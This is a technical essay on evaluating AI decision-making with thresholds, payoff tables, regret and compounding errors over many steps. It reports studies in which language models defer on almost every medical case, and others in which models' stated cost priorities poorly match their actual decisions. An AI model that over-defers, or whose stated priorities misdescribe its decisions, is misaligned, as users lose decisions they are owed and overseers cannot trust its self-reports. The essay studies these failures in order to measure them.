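| Thresholds | System 1 | Halving assistant | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 49 | 187 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 530 |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 50 | 20 | 540 |

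Over all thresholds, the halving assistant looks 49 times worse than System 1. About 97 percent of its regret comes from groups D and E at thresholds above 0.25, which suit an owner who thinks a harmful request is less than three times as bad as a short delay. But an owner who is certain their threshold is between 0.04 and 0.06 should prefer the halving assistant.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and restrict the range of thresholds. Their *bounded* Brier score clips beliefs to this range, moving any belief outside it to the nearest limit. The evaluator calculates the Brier score of the clipped beliefs, subtracts the Brier score of the outcomes clipped in the same way, and divides by the width of the range. Clipping works because a belief outside the range leads to the same action at every threshold inside it, so its exact value doesn't matter. The score therefore no longer rewards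 accuracy outside the range. An honest report is still among the best possible reports, but others may score equally well.

They tested the idea on predictions of breast cancer, where doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk. Published thresholds range from 1.66 to 3 percent. Of the four models, the one they trained for a 2 percent threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best bounded score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that used the ordinary score would have rejected the model that led to the best treatment decisions.

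This settles the complaint about implausible thresholds, but people still disagree about whether to average at all. Users of decision curves usually don't. If one system is best at every plausible threshold, the owner can choose it without averaging. An average is needed only when the curves cross within that range, and it then requires an assumption about how the costs change with the threshold.

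A lower threshold can mean either that misses are worse or that false alarms are less bad. Net benefit fixes the cost of a miss at 1 and varies only the cost of a false alarm, while the Brier score fixes the sum of the two costs. Flores and colleagues prefer the second convention for cases such as prostate screening, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are.

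Millard and colleagues show that neither convention holds in general. A doctor might use a higher threshold for statins combined with lifestyle advice than for the advice alone, because the statins add expense and side effects. But the sum of the error costs would be the same for both treatments only if the statins did no good. In prostate screening, younger patients have more years to gain and fewer complications, so both error costs change with age, not necessarily by equal amounts.

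Two owners of the assistant may lose the same amount from a delay but different amounts from a harmful request. Neither convention would suit them, so it is safer to calculate each owner's total cost from that owner's actual costs and then average the totals.

### Choosing the range

The limits should come from the people who bear the consequences. Flores and colleagues adopt the reasoning that doctors use for decision curves. A threshold is too low if the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting. Flores and colleagues give every threshold within the limits equal weight. Other researchers have proposed bell-shaped weights, but these require experts to say both where the plausible thresholds lie and how spread out they are, which is hard to elicit or defend.

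For the assistant, an evaluator could ask the owner for the smallest and largest number of needless delays worth accepting to stop one harmful request. Answers of 9 and 49 give a threshold range of 0.02 to 0.10. In the table above, System 1 has the lower average regret over that range, but the halving assistant has the lower average over the narrower one.

An evaluator who picks the range after seeing the results could therefore determine which system wins. The remedy is to fix the range beforehand, record who chose it and why, and check whether slightly different limits change the ranking. Plotting the whole curve makes this check easy. In the breast cancer study, the ranking stayed the same under moderate changes to the limits but reversed as the range widened towards 0 and 1.

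What counts as equal weight also depends on the scale. Cost ratios from 9 to 99 give thresholds from 0.10 to 0.01. Spreading the weight evenly over probability puts half of it on ratios below about 17. On the log-odds scale, that midpoint is about 30. The bounded version of log loss, also by Flores and colleagues, uses the log-odds scale and is the more natural choice if the owner thinks of costs in multiples.

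### Inherited and re-tuned thresholds

A sweep can also show whether a threshold still works after the system changes. An *inherited* threshold is one chosen for an earlier version. A *re-tuned* threshold is the one that works best for the new version on cases with known answers.

Re-tuning helps if the new probabilities are on the wrong scale but in the right order. The halving assistant has a regret of 20 with the inherited threshold of 0.05, and none if the owner lowers the cutoff to 0.025. The best cutoff for System 1 reduces its regret only from 50 to 20, because no cutoff can put groups B and C back in the right order. System 2 gains nothing, because its dangerous requests have the same score as 700 routine ones and any cutoff that stops the dangerous requests also stops the routine ones. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a curve of the best net benefit any cutoff could achieve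 to the plot, so that readers can see how much re-tuning could help.

In their robot-push study, Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold after extra training had distorted a model's probabilities. Each simulated push ends in one of 12 outcomes, nine of which count as hazards. The outcome depends on friction, delay and position errors that the model can't observe. Shi and colleagues ran 80 combinations of these for every situation, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. They first trained a small language model on these frequencies until its hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average in new layouts.

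They then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge truthfully picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. They used the *Bradley-Terry* method, a standard way to learn from such choices, which raises the probability of the chosen outcome relative to that of the other.

An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons by being close to what did happen. Suppose a cube stops 10 cm short of a mark half the time and 10 cm past it the other half. When the judge compares "on the mark" with "short", "on the mark" wins whenever the cube goes past, which is half the time. It also wins half its comparisons with "past". The method therefore assigns each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, including "on the mark", which never occurs.

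In the main experiment, this training raised the probability assigned to outcomes that had never occurred in a given situation from under 1 percent to about 40 percent. More comparisons didn't help, because the distorted probabilities are the method's target. Training on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule did not produce the distortion.

The researchers had chosen a threshold of 0.23 for the original model, with a successful push earning 100 points and a hazard losing 300. With the same threshold, the distorted model wrongly refused about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent, but never allowed a push that it should have refused. It earned 3.2 points less per decision than the model that had learned from the comparisons correctly. In situations outside the training set, it earned 1.3 to 1.8 points less.

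Re-tuning raised the distorted model's threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 and brought the model within one point of the other. The training had inflated the hazard probabilities but had largely kept the situations in order of risk. However, re-tuning needs situations with known probabilities, and people use comparisons because such data are scarce. Even after re-tuning, the distorted model's regret was about 5 points higher than the other model's when the task was to pick the best of several pushes instead of accepting or refusing one.

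The loss depended on where the misplaced probability went. Nearly half of that probability fell on four physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that drops below the table and ends up on top of it, and all four counted as hazards. After the researchers removed these outcomes and retrained the models, about 29 percentage points were still misplaced, but the average loss over six repetitions fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. With 16 times as many comparisons, the loss rose to 1.8 points, though they ran that test only once.

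The loss also depended on the penalties for errors. When the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, the distorted model did 5 to 6 points better than its rival, because it overestimated the risk of hazards and so avoided some of them. Both did worse than the original model, and the advantage did not hold up with more comparisons. Testing only at that ratio could have made a flaw in the probabilities look like good judgement.

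The experiment used one small model, one simulated task and one type of judge. It shows that this kind of training can distort accurate probabilities and make an old threshold unsuitable, but not how often that happens in practice.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The formula *F* / (*M* + *F*) gives the best threshold for someone who knows the true probability. People usually have only an estimate and act as if it were true. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, judges this practice by its *maximum regret*. For each possible true probability, he multiplies the regret of a wrong action by the chance that the data lead to one. The maximum regret is the largest of these products.

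With very little data, the textbook threshold can do badly on this measure. Suppose the assistant meets a new type of request and estimates its risk from four past examples, with the usual threshold of 0.05. If none was harmful, the estimate is 0 and the assistant executes. If any was harmful, the estimate is at least 0.25 and it holds. Expected regret is highest when the true probability of harm is 0.24. Four harmless examples in a row then occur a third of the time, and executing has a regret of 3.8, so the expected regret is about 1.27. Holding every request of this type, whatever the examples show, has a regret of at most 1, so it is the better choice on this measure. With ten examples, the textbook rule's maximum regret falls to about 0.40, making it better than always holding.

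Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, call the joint choice of a prediction method and a threshold the *prediction-threshold problem*. They first consider unlimited data, where the textbook threshold has zero maximum regret if the predictions are correct, whatever the error costs are. A researcher can then publish the probabilities and let each user apply their own threshold, which is the assumption behind the second kind of sweep.

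Even correct predictions can do harm if people with different costs have to share one threshold. Suppose half of a group should have a threshold of 0.1 and the other half one of 0.9, but a guideline uses 0.5 for everyone. If the two error costs add up to 1, the maximum regret is 0.4. Ignoring the predictions and choosing each half's action from its costs alone would reduce the maximum regret to 0.1.

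If the prediction model is wrong, more data won't necessarily fix the problem, and the textbook threshold may no longer be best. Dominitz and Manski examine the common case in which researchers have evidence about one group and assume that the same risk applies to others. If nothing is known about the other groups, the prediction contains no information about them. An extreme threshold then minimises maximum regret, and the decision depends only on the error costs. If an assistant's 1 percent risk estimate comes from office workers' requests, its owner should not rely on it for requests from anonymous users. The regret from executing an anonymous request could be as high as 19, compared with at most 1 from holding it.

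This caution comes from allowing any true probability. Dominitz and Manski also calculated maximum regret for four groups, assuming that risk never falls from one group to the next. Wrong models then often came close to zero maximum regret, provided the thresholds were chosen to suit them. Manski accepts that someone who can credibly say how likely each true probability is may prefer to minimise average regret instead of maximum regret.

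## Varying the payoffs and their wording

A threshold sweep changes the costs only in the evaluator's calculation, so it can't show whether a system adapts to new stakes. To test that, the evaluator has to tell the system the new costs and ask for the decision again. A system is ignoring the stakes if its action stays the same when the new costs should alter it. If the action changes when it shouldn't, the system is reacting to the wording or to the size of the numbers.

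### Building the payoff tables

A *payoff table* lists the result of each action in each possible state of the world. For the assistant, the two states are a harmful request and a harmless one. The evaluator keeps the description of the request exactly the same and varies only the table. These are five versions for a request from group C, which has a 0.06 probability of harm:

| Version | Cost of executing (harmful / harmless) | Cost of holding (harmful / harmless) | Threshold | Best action |
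|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.05 | hold |
| All costs multiplied by 100 | 1,900 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0.05 | hold |
| Both actions cost 30 more if the request is harmful | 49 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 0.05 | hold |
| A missed harm costs 10 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.091 | execute |
| Holding costs 0.5 more in either state | 19 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.075 | execute |

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves their ratio, and so the threshold, unchanged. Adding 30 to the cost of both actions when the request is harmful adds 30 × *p* to both expected costs, so the difference between them stays the same. The 30 might be the cost of investigating every harmful request, whether or not the assistant executed it. Adding a cost to only one action, as in the last row, moves the threshold.

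A system that takes the stakes into account may still choose the same action when the costs change. Lowering the cost of a missed harm from 19 to 10 should change the decision only for beliefs between 0.05 and 0.091. For example, an assistant should hold a request from group D under both cost tables. The evaluator should therefore collect the system's beliefs first, then choose costs that put thresholds on either side of them.

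The tests for changes that shouldn't matter also need suitable cases. An assistant that compares the 49 in the third row with the 1, and overlooks the 30, would put the threshold at 0.02. It would still hold a group C request, so the mistake would show up only in group B. Because random sampling also flips some decisions, the evaluator should compare the flip rate between tables with the flip rate between repeats of the same table.

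Multiplying every cost by the same number is sure to leave the best decision unchanged only if the costs already measure how bad each result is. Someone who would risk 19 dollars to save 1 dollar may reasonably refuse to risk 19 million dollars to save 1 million. It is safer to state the costs in points and ask the system to minimise the average cost.

Suppose the assistant has a third action, deferring to a reviewer, which costs 0.4 in either state. For a group C request, the expected cost is 1.14 for executing and 0.94 for holding, so the assistant should defer. If a review costs 2, it should hold the request. The evaluator has to include the review cost when rescaling. If the error costs rise a hundredfold but a review still costs 0.4, the decision changes, and the assistant should send all 1,000 requests to the reviewer.

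### One decision in several wordings

The same choice can also appear as insurance, a bet, a fee or a set of rewards. This table gives the payoffs for five wordings of the assistant's decision, with losses as negative numbers. "Hold" means the option that is right if the request is harmful, such as buying the insurance or placing the bet.

| Wording | Hold (harmful / harmless) | Execute (harmful / harmless) |
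|---|---|---|
| Costs of errors | 0 / −1 | −19 / 0 |
| Insurance: pay 1 for cover against a loss of 20 | −1 / −1 | −20 / 0 |
| Bet: stake 1 to win 19 | +19 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Fee: 20 if the request is harmful, or 1 for certain | +20 / 0 | +1 / +1 |
| Rewards for correct decisions | +19 / 0 | 0 / +1 |

In every row, the payoff for holding is 19 higher than for executing if the request is harmful and 1 lower if it is harmless. The rows differ only by a constant added to both payoffs in a given state, so the threshold is always 0.05.

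Yamin and colleagues built a large set of such variants for *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and hospital readmissions, and wrote the 200 cases as prose. They combined each case with five pairs of error costs, which put the threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 or 0.909, and worded each combination in eight ways, including the insurance, bet and fee above. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 prompts for each way of asking. None of the prompts stated the threshold.

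### Two ways to be inconsistent

The study measures two failures separately. *Belief distortion* is a change in the reported probability when only the payoffs are added to the prompt. To measure it, the researchers asked for the probability alone five times and averaged the answers. They then presented the same case with a decision, asked for a probability and an action together, and took the average absolute difference between the two probabilities. *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that contradict the probability reported in the same answer.

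Suppose an assistant, asked only for a probability, reports 0.06 for a request. If it reports 0.10 when it must also decide whether to execute or hold the request, and it holds it, it has distorted its belief by 0.04 but made no decision error. If it reports 0.06 again and executes the request, it has made a decision error without distorting its belief.

Random sampling makes the two probabilities differ even if the payoffs have no effect. If σ₁ is the spread of the probability reported with the decision, and σ₂ the spread of a single probability reported alone, the expected difference from noise is about

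√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

The 5 appears because the comparison uses an average of five answers. If both spreads are 0.05, an undistorted model would show a difference of about 0.044 from noise alone. The researchers removed this noise by subtracting its square from the square of the measured difference and taking the root, so a measured difference of 0.10 would count as a distortion of about 0.09.

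The six models tested were small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. When asked for a direct answer, every model contradicted its own stated belief in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. Random choices would do so half the time. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. The answer format put the probability just before the decision, which should have made consistency easier, so the result is worse than it may seem. Adding the payoffs also shifted the models' beliefs by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise.

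When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate fell to between 5 and 8 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwens. The other three models still erred in 15 to 50 percent of cases, even with a worked example. The first three could therefore usually apply the rule, but often failed to without writing out the calculation.

Both measures test coherence, so a system can pass while being dangerously wrong. System 2 assigns a 0.005 probability of harm to each of the 50 most dangerous requests. If it keeps and acts on that probability whatever the payoffs, it scores perfectly on both measures but still has a regret of 540. Like any agreement score, decision error counts every contradiction equally, so the evaluator should report the margins too.

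### What training changed

The researchers then trained the models to leave their reported belief unchanged and take the action it implied. They never used true outcomes as training targets. One version of the training used short answers, and the other included the calculation. The researchers left five subjects and some of the wordings out of the training to test whether the models had learned the rule or just the phrasing.

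Short-answer training reduced decision errors for every model. The improvement carried over well to new subjects. Five of the six models had error rates there within three percentage points of their rates on familiar subjects, and the sixth had a lower rate. The improvement carried over less well to new payoff structures. When the training left out a whole class of wordings, such as the bet together with a similar trading contract, the models still erred in 16 to 43 percent of cases.

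Training with the calculation brought the error below 2 percent for three models on wordings they had seen. On unfamiliar classes of wording, however, three models did worse after training than they had before it, when they were only asked to reason. A test that uses only familiar wordings would not reveal this, so an evaluator should keep some payoff structures out of the training data.

Belief distortion showed the opposite pattern. Short-answer training reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.12. New wordings raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it.

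Another test left out one or both error costs in half of the cases, as in the example of the student who might drop out, and the model had to say which costs, if any, were missing. When asked directly, the untrained models were right in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50 percent, so the models must have misjudged some of the complete cases as well.

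Short-answer training raised the score to 85 percent for one model and at least 93 percent for the others, but these models still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 percent of the complete cases. The best arrangement for five of the six models used two trained models, one to check whether the costs were complete and another to decide. It gave the right response in 88 to 99 percent of cases.

### Stated penalties in larger models

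In the triage study, some larger models followed stated cost ratios closely. Results have been less encouraging on factual questions where a right answer earns a point, a wrong one incurs a penalty and abstaining scores zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models rarely abstained even as the penalty rose, so their average scores collapsed. Their accuracy and reported confidence didn't change much, which means that their beliefs were stable but they didn't account for the stakes when deciding whether to answer. Telling them to use their confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

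How the question was asked may explain part of the contrast with triage. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier tests with multiple-choice questions in which models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their score. They chose better when the decision was presented on its own, as in the triage prompts, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected values.

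The same paper reports that Zong and colleagues (2026) found models far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. This is a fault because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, should not change a model's decision. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0. A model should then answer only if it is at least 75 percent sure. If we halve all three payoffs and add 0.5 to each, a right answer still earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.5. The threshold is still 75 percent, but a model that responds to the reward for abstaining and not to the penalty will abstain more often.

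Training can make models respond to penalties, but it may teach one particular threshold more readily than the general rule for adjusting the threshold to the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, did better than a single model trained to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt. An owner who expects error costs to change should test the model at several penalties, including some not used in training.

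*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of its 15,000 questions its own error cost. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least damage, and the researchers turned these choices into a scale. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the correct response was to refuse. The model being tested lost 2 points if it refused an answerable question.

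GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, the most of the 20 models. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered only 62 percent correctly but had the highest utility score, 0.82 against 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is the best possible. Much of this gap may come from refusals rather than from differences in the penalties, because Gemini correctly refused 92 percent of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol only 62 percent. Scoring the same answers with an equal penalty for every error would show how much the varied penalties contribute.

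### Deferral, self-reports and steering

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* examines decisions with a deferral option. Yamin and colleagues used the same models as in their test of reported beliefs and the same four medical domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They estimated each model's implied costs for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral.

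When the prompt stated no costs, some models deferred on almost every case in some domains. The fit gives deferral a cost near zero for these models, but the prompt may be partly responsible. It asked whether the model could make a decision and, separately, what it would decide if it had to. The prompt attached no cost to answering "no" to the first question, so a model could defer without weighing deferral against the errors.

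The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one that the same model had given in another conversation. A model's own estimate adds no evidence about the patient and doesn't change the costs, so a coherent decision maker should act as before. The change suggests that the models didn't fully use their own estimates unless the prompt included them.

The researchers also asked each model for the relative costs of the three results, once for the domain in general and once for individual patients. They then counted how often the model's decisions matched the best action under those costs and its own beliefs:

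| Model | General self-report | Self-report for the patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The self-reports describe behaviour poorly, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. The question also asked what the costs *should* be, so a model may have answered honestly and then failed to act on its answer, which is a different fault from misdescribing its own policy. In either case, an owner can't rely on a model's stated priorities to predict its decisions.

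When the prompt stated a set of costs, the implied ratios usually moved towards them, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the stated costs most often, and Llama overshot them most often.

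Stating the costs also changed the probabilities that some models gave. Llama's probabilities typically shifted by 0.22 when the prompt included costs, compared with 0.10 between repeats of the plain question. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09, so most of that shift could be noise.

To see why steering fell short, the researchers predicted how much each prompt would reduce the model's losses. When they assumed that the model fully adopted the stated costs, their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. Some of this increase arises because the costs were fitted to the same decisions they helped predict, but the increase is consistent with models adopting the stated costs only partly.

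### Costs that depend on the action not taken

All of these tables assign a cost to each combination of action and state of the world. This is enough for the assistant as long as harmfulness is a fact about the request, but it may not be when the action itself can cause the bad outcome. Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient with a treatment than to fail to save one by withholding it. To apply that view, an evaluator has to know what would have happened under the other action.

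Suppose that in a large trial 60 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 50 percent of untreated ones. Two very different populations of 100 patients fit these results:

| Kind of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50 | 10 |
| Survives only if treated | 10 | 50 |
| Survives only if untreated | 0 | 40 |
| Dies either way | 40 | 0 |

If a death caused is as bad as a death not prevented, treating everyone is worth 10 lives in both populations. If a death caused counts double, treating everyone is still worth 10 in the first population but 50 − 80 = −30 in the second. No trial can distinguish the two populations, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't. With the double weighting, the value of treating everyone is therefore *not identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

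Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, respond by calculating the range of possible values and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The choice depends on which policy the loss is measured against. In the example, treating everyone could be as much as 30 worse or 10 better than treating nobody, so a doctor whose standard is no treatment should not treat, while a doctor whose standard is treatment should continue it. If the loss is measured against the best policy for whichever population is real, treating nobody has the smaller maximum regret, 10 against 30.

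They applied the method to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a diagnostic catheter placed in the artery to the lungs. They considered simple rules based on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and on whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. When harm and benefit had equal weight, the rule assigned the catheter only to patients without such an order whose estimated chance of survival was below about 50 percent. As the weight on harm rose from half the weight on benefit to twice it, the rules based on a standard of always or never using the catheter went from assigning it to most patients to assigning it to none. Patients were not randomly assigned to receive the catheter, so the results also assume that the records include everything that influenced both its use and survival.

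Some costs that depend on the untaken action do not cause this problem. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that, under the same assumption about the records, data can rank policies if and only if the cost is *additive*. An additive cost is a sum of separate costs for the outcome under each action, with nothing added for a particular combination of outcomes. A cost that is higher for a death when the patient would otherwise have lived is not additive, because it depends on such a combination.

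With two actions, an additive cost always ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary payoff table. The additive cost is the cost of what happened plus a regret cost for what would have happened under the other action. Subtracting the regret costs for both actions' outcomes changes the total by the same amount whichever action is taken, just as adding 30 to both actions did for a harmful request. The ranking therefore stays the same, and the remaining cost depends only on the action taken and its result. With three or more actions, this equivalence can fail. For example, a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone may want to count regret for every milder option that would also have prevented a crime. Evaluators can still use data to rank policies under that cost, but an ordinary table may not reproduce the ranking.

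The assistant would face the same problem if the event were the loss of a file within a day. Executing a clean-up request might delete the file, while holding it might let a full disk destroy the file. If the owner thinks a loss that the assistant causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, the evaluator can't tell from records of past requests which policy is better. But in software, unlike in medicine, the evaluator can execute the request in one copy of the system, hold it in another and observe both outcomes, provided that the copies behave like the original.

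## Measuring regret over many steps

The decisions considered so far were independent, but in a long job each action changes the situation the system faces next. An assistant that overwrites a file at step 3 may need the original contents at step 60, so the harm from an action may not appear until many steps later.

### Value and the regret of a whole policy

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Suppose a job has *H* steps and each step brings a payoff, with costs counted as negative payoffs. The *value* of a situation under a policy is the expected total payoff from the current step to the end if the policy makes every remaining choice. The *optimal value*, *V*, is the highest value any policy can achieve from that situation. The *action value*, *Q*, is the expected total payoff from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards. *V* − *Q* is therefore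 zero for a best action and positive for any other. When only one step remains, this difference is the one-step regret from the earlier sections.

The *regret of a policy* is the optimal value at the start of the job minus the policy's own value there. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that divides this total among the individual actions, now known as the *performance-difference lemma*. They stated it for an endless run in which later payoffs count for less. For a job of *H* steps it becomes

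regret = the sum, over steps *h* = 1 to *H*, of E[*V*(*s*ₕ) − *Q*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ)]

Here *s*ₕ is the situation at step *h*, including the number of steps left, and *a*ₕ is the action the system takes there. E is an average over runs in which the system makes every choice.

The proof uses the fact that *Q*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) is the average of the payoff at step *h* plus *V*(*s*ₕ₊₁), the optimal value of the next situation. Each term of the sum is therefore the average of *V*(*s*ₕ) − payoff − *V*(*s*ₕ₊₁). Adding the terms cancels every *V* except the one at the start. This leaves the optimal value at the start minus the expected total payoff, which is the regret.

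The lemma evaluates each action in the situation that the system's own earlier actions produced, assuming optimal play afterward. A test on recordings of a reference policy instead uses the situations that policy reached. If the system's mistakes lead to situations the reference policy never reaches, the recordings contain no evidence of how the system behaves there.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so an evaluator can use a reference that isn't optimal. *V* and *Q* then assume that the reference makes the later choices, and a term is negative wherever the system's choice is better than the reference's. The two policies can also swap roles, so that the sum runs over the situations the reference encounters. The loss at each one then depends on how the evaluated system would continue from there, which a recording doesn't show either.

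### Errors that compound

Suppose the assistant carries out a job of 100 steps. The reference policy makes no errors, and the assistant has a 1 percent chance of error at each step as long as everything is in order. Three kinds of error are possible:

- A *contained* error costs 1, and the damage then stops.
- A *permanent* error costs 1 at that step and at every later step, whatever the assistant does.
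- An *unrepaired* error has the same costs, but a free command at any later step would end the damage at once. The assistant never issues it, because it learned from a reference that never needed it.

With contained errors, the expected regret is 100 × 0.01 = 1. With permanent errors, each step adds 1 to the regret if an error has occurred by then, and the probability of that at step *h* is 1 − 0.99^*h*. These probabilities sum to about 37 over 100 steps. The total is the same for unrepaired errors.

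| Kind of error | Agreement in the reference's situations | Regret calculated in those situations | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent | 99% | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Unrepaired | 99% | 1 | 37.2 |

The agreement score is the same in all three rows. Weighting each disagreement by *V* − *Q* reveals the permanent errors, since an error at the first step loses 100 and one at the last step loses 1. The result is too high because the recorded job continues undamaged after each disagreement, so the calculation can count the loss of the same job more than once.

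Weighting doesn't show that errors go unrepaired. Optimal play would fix such an error at the next step, so the error alone loses only 1. The assistant makes such an error in 63 percent of runs, for an expected loss of 0.63. The remaining 36.6, or 98 percent of the regret, comes from failing to issue the repair command in situations the reference never reaches. If the evaluator instead compares the assistant's actions with what the reference would do in the situations the assistant reaches, agreement drops from 99 percent to about 63 percent.

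Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, called these *compounding errors* and showed that they lead to a regret bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. An error can add regret at every remaining step, and a longer job has both more chances of error and more steps that each error can affect. With permanent errors, doubling the job to 200 steps raises the regret from 37 to 114, which is less than fourfold because many runs are ruined early. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the same doubling raises the regret from 4.9 to 18.8, which is nearly fourfold.

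### When the growth can be avoided

The quadratic bound is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe when a system that learns by imitating an expert can do better. One condition is that mistakes are recoverable. The *recoverability parameter* is the largest loss from a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately after. It is 1 for contained and unrepaired errors, and 100 for permanent ones.

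If the parameter stays small as jobs get longer, regret grows only linearly under DAgger, a training method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. The learner acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. An assistant trained this way would see examples of the repair command. When errors are permanent, the method offers no such improvement because it can't undo them.

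Foster and colleagues show that imitation from recordings alone can also avoid quadratic growth. Their result holds when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and the learner uses one rule throughout the job instead of learning a separate rule for each step. The learner also has to train with *log loss*, which penalises it for giving the expert's actions a low probability, and one of its candidate rules has to match the expert. Under these conditions, regret grows at most linearly with the length of the job. If the expert chooses partly at random, quadratic growth can return unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

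They tested this on a simulated walking robot, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 300 steps. After they scaled the total reward to a common range, regret did not grow with the length of the run. Their results for text generation were less clear.

The assistant in the example, which has a 1 percent chance of a permanent error at each step, still has a regret of 37 no matter how it was trained. The theorem is about how much a learner can achieve with a given number of recorded runs, and its proof compares whole runs instead of single steps.

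Two policies produce the same run until they first disagree, so regret is at most the chance of any disagreement during a run multiplied by the range of possible totals. Here the chance is 0.63 and the range is 100, so regret is at most 63. The bound is loose but valid, even though it uses only the reference's recordings. Reporting that the assistant completes just 37 percent of the recorded runs without a disagreement also conveys the danger better than reporting 99 percent agreement per step.

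### Looking before acting

Over several steps, a system can also gather information before it commits to a decision. This option changes the threshold even if error costs stay the same.

Suppose the assistant can try a request in a sandbox first. This dry run costs 0.1 and flags 90 percent of harmful requests, but also 10 percent of harmless ones. These are the expected costs per request:

| Group | Probability of harm | Execute | Hold | Dry run, then the better action | Cheapest |
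|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.995 | 0.195 | execute |
| B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.272 | dry run |
| C | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.308 | dry run |
| D | 0.50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | hold |
| E | 0.95 | 18.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | hold |

The dry run is useful only where its result could change the action. For a request in group A, a flag raises the probability of harm only to 0.043, so the assistant should execute the request whatever the result. For a request in group D, the probability is still 0.1 after a clean result, so the assistant should hold it whatever the result.

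The single threshold of 0.05 therefore becomes two. The assistant should execute when the probability is below about 0.012, hold when it is above about 0.286, and do a dry run in between. The original reference policy had zero regret when it could only execute or hold. Adding the dry run reduces the lowest possible total cost from 295 to 158.6, so the same policy now has a regret of 136.4. An evaluation that only lets the assistant execute or hold can't detect this failure to check first.

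The *Tiger problem* is a standard test of this skill. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The player can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. If the player had to open a door immediately, the better choice would be the door with a probability above 0.5 of being safe. If the player could leave with a reward of 0 instead, opening a door would be worthwhile only if its probability of being safe were above 100/110, or about 0.91.

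Listening raises the threshold further. The player's belief depends only on the difference between the number of reports for each side. The following payoffs assume that the game ends when a door opens and that payoffs shrink by 5 percent with each step of delay:

| Lead in reports for one door | Probability that it is safe | Expected payoff from opening it | Expected payoff from listening, then playing optimally |
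|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

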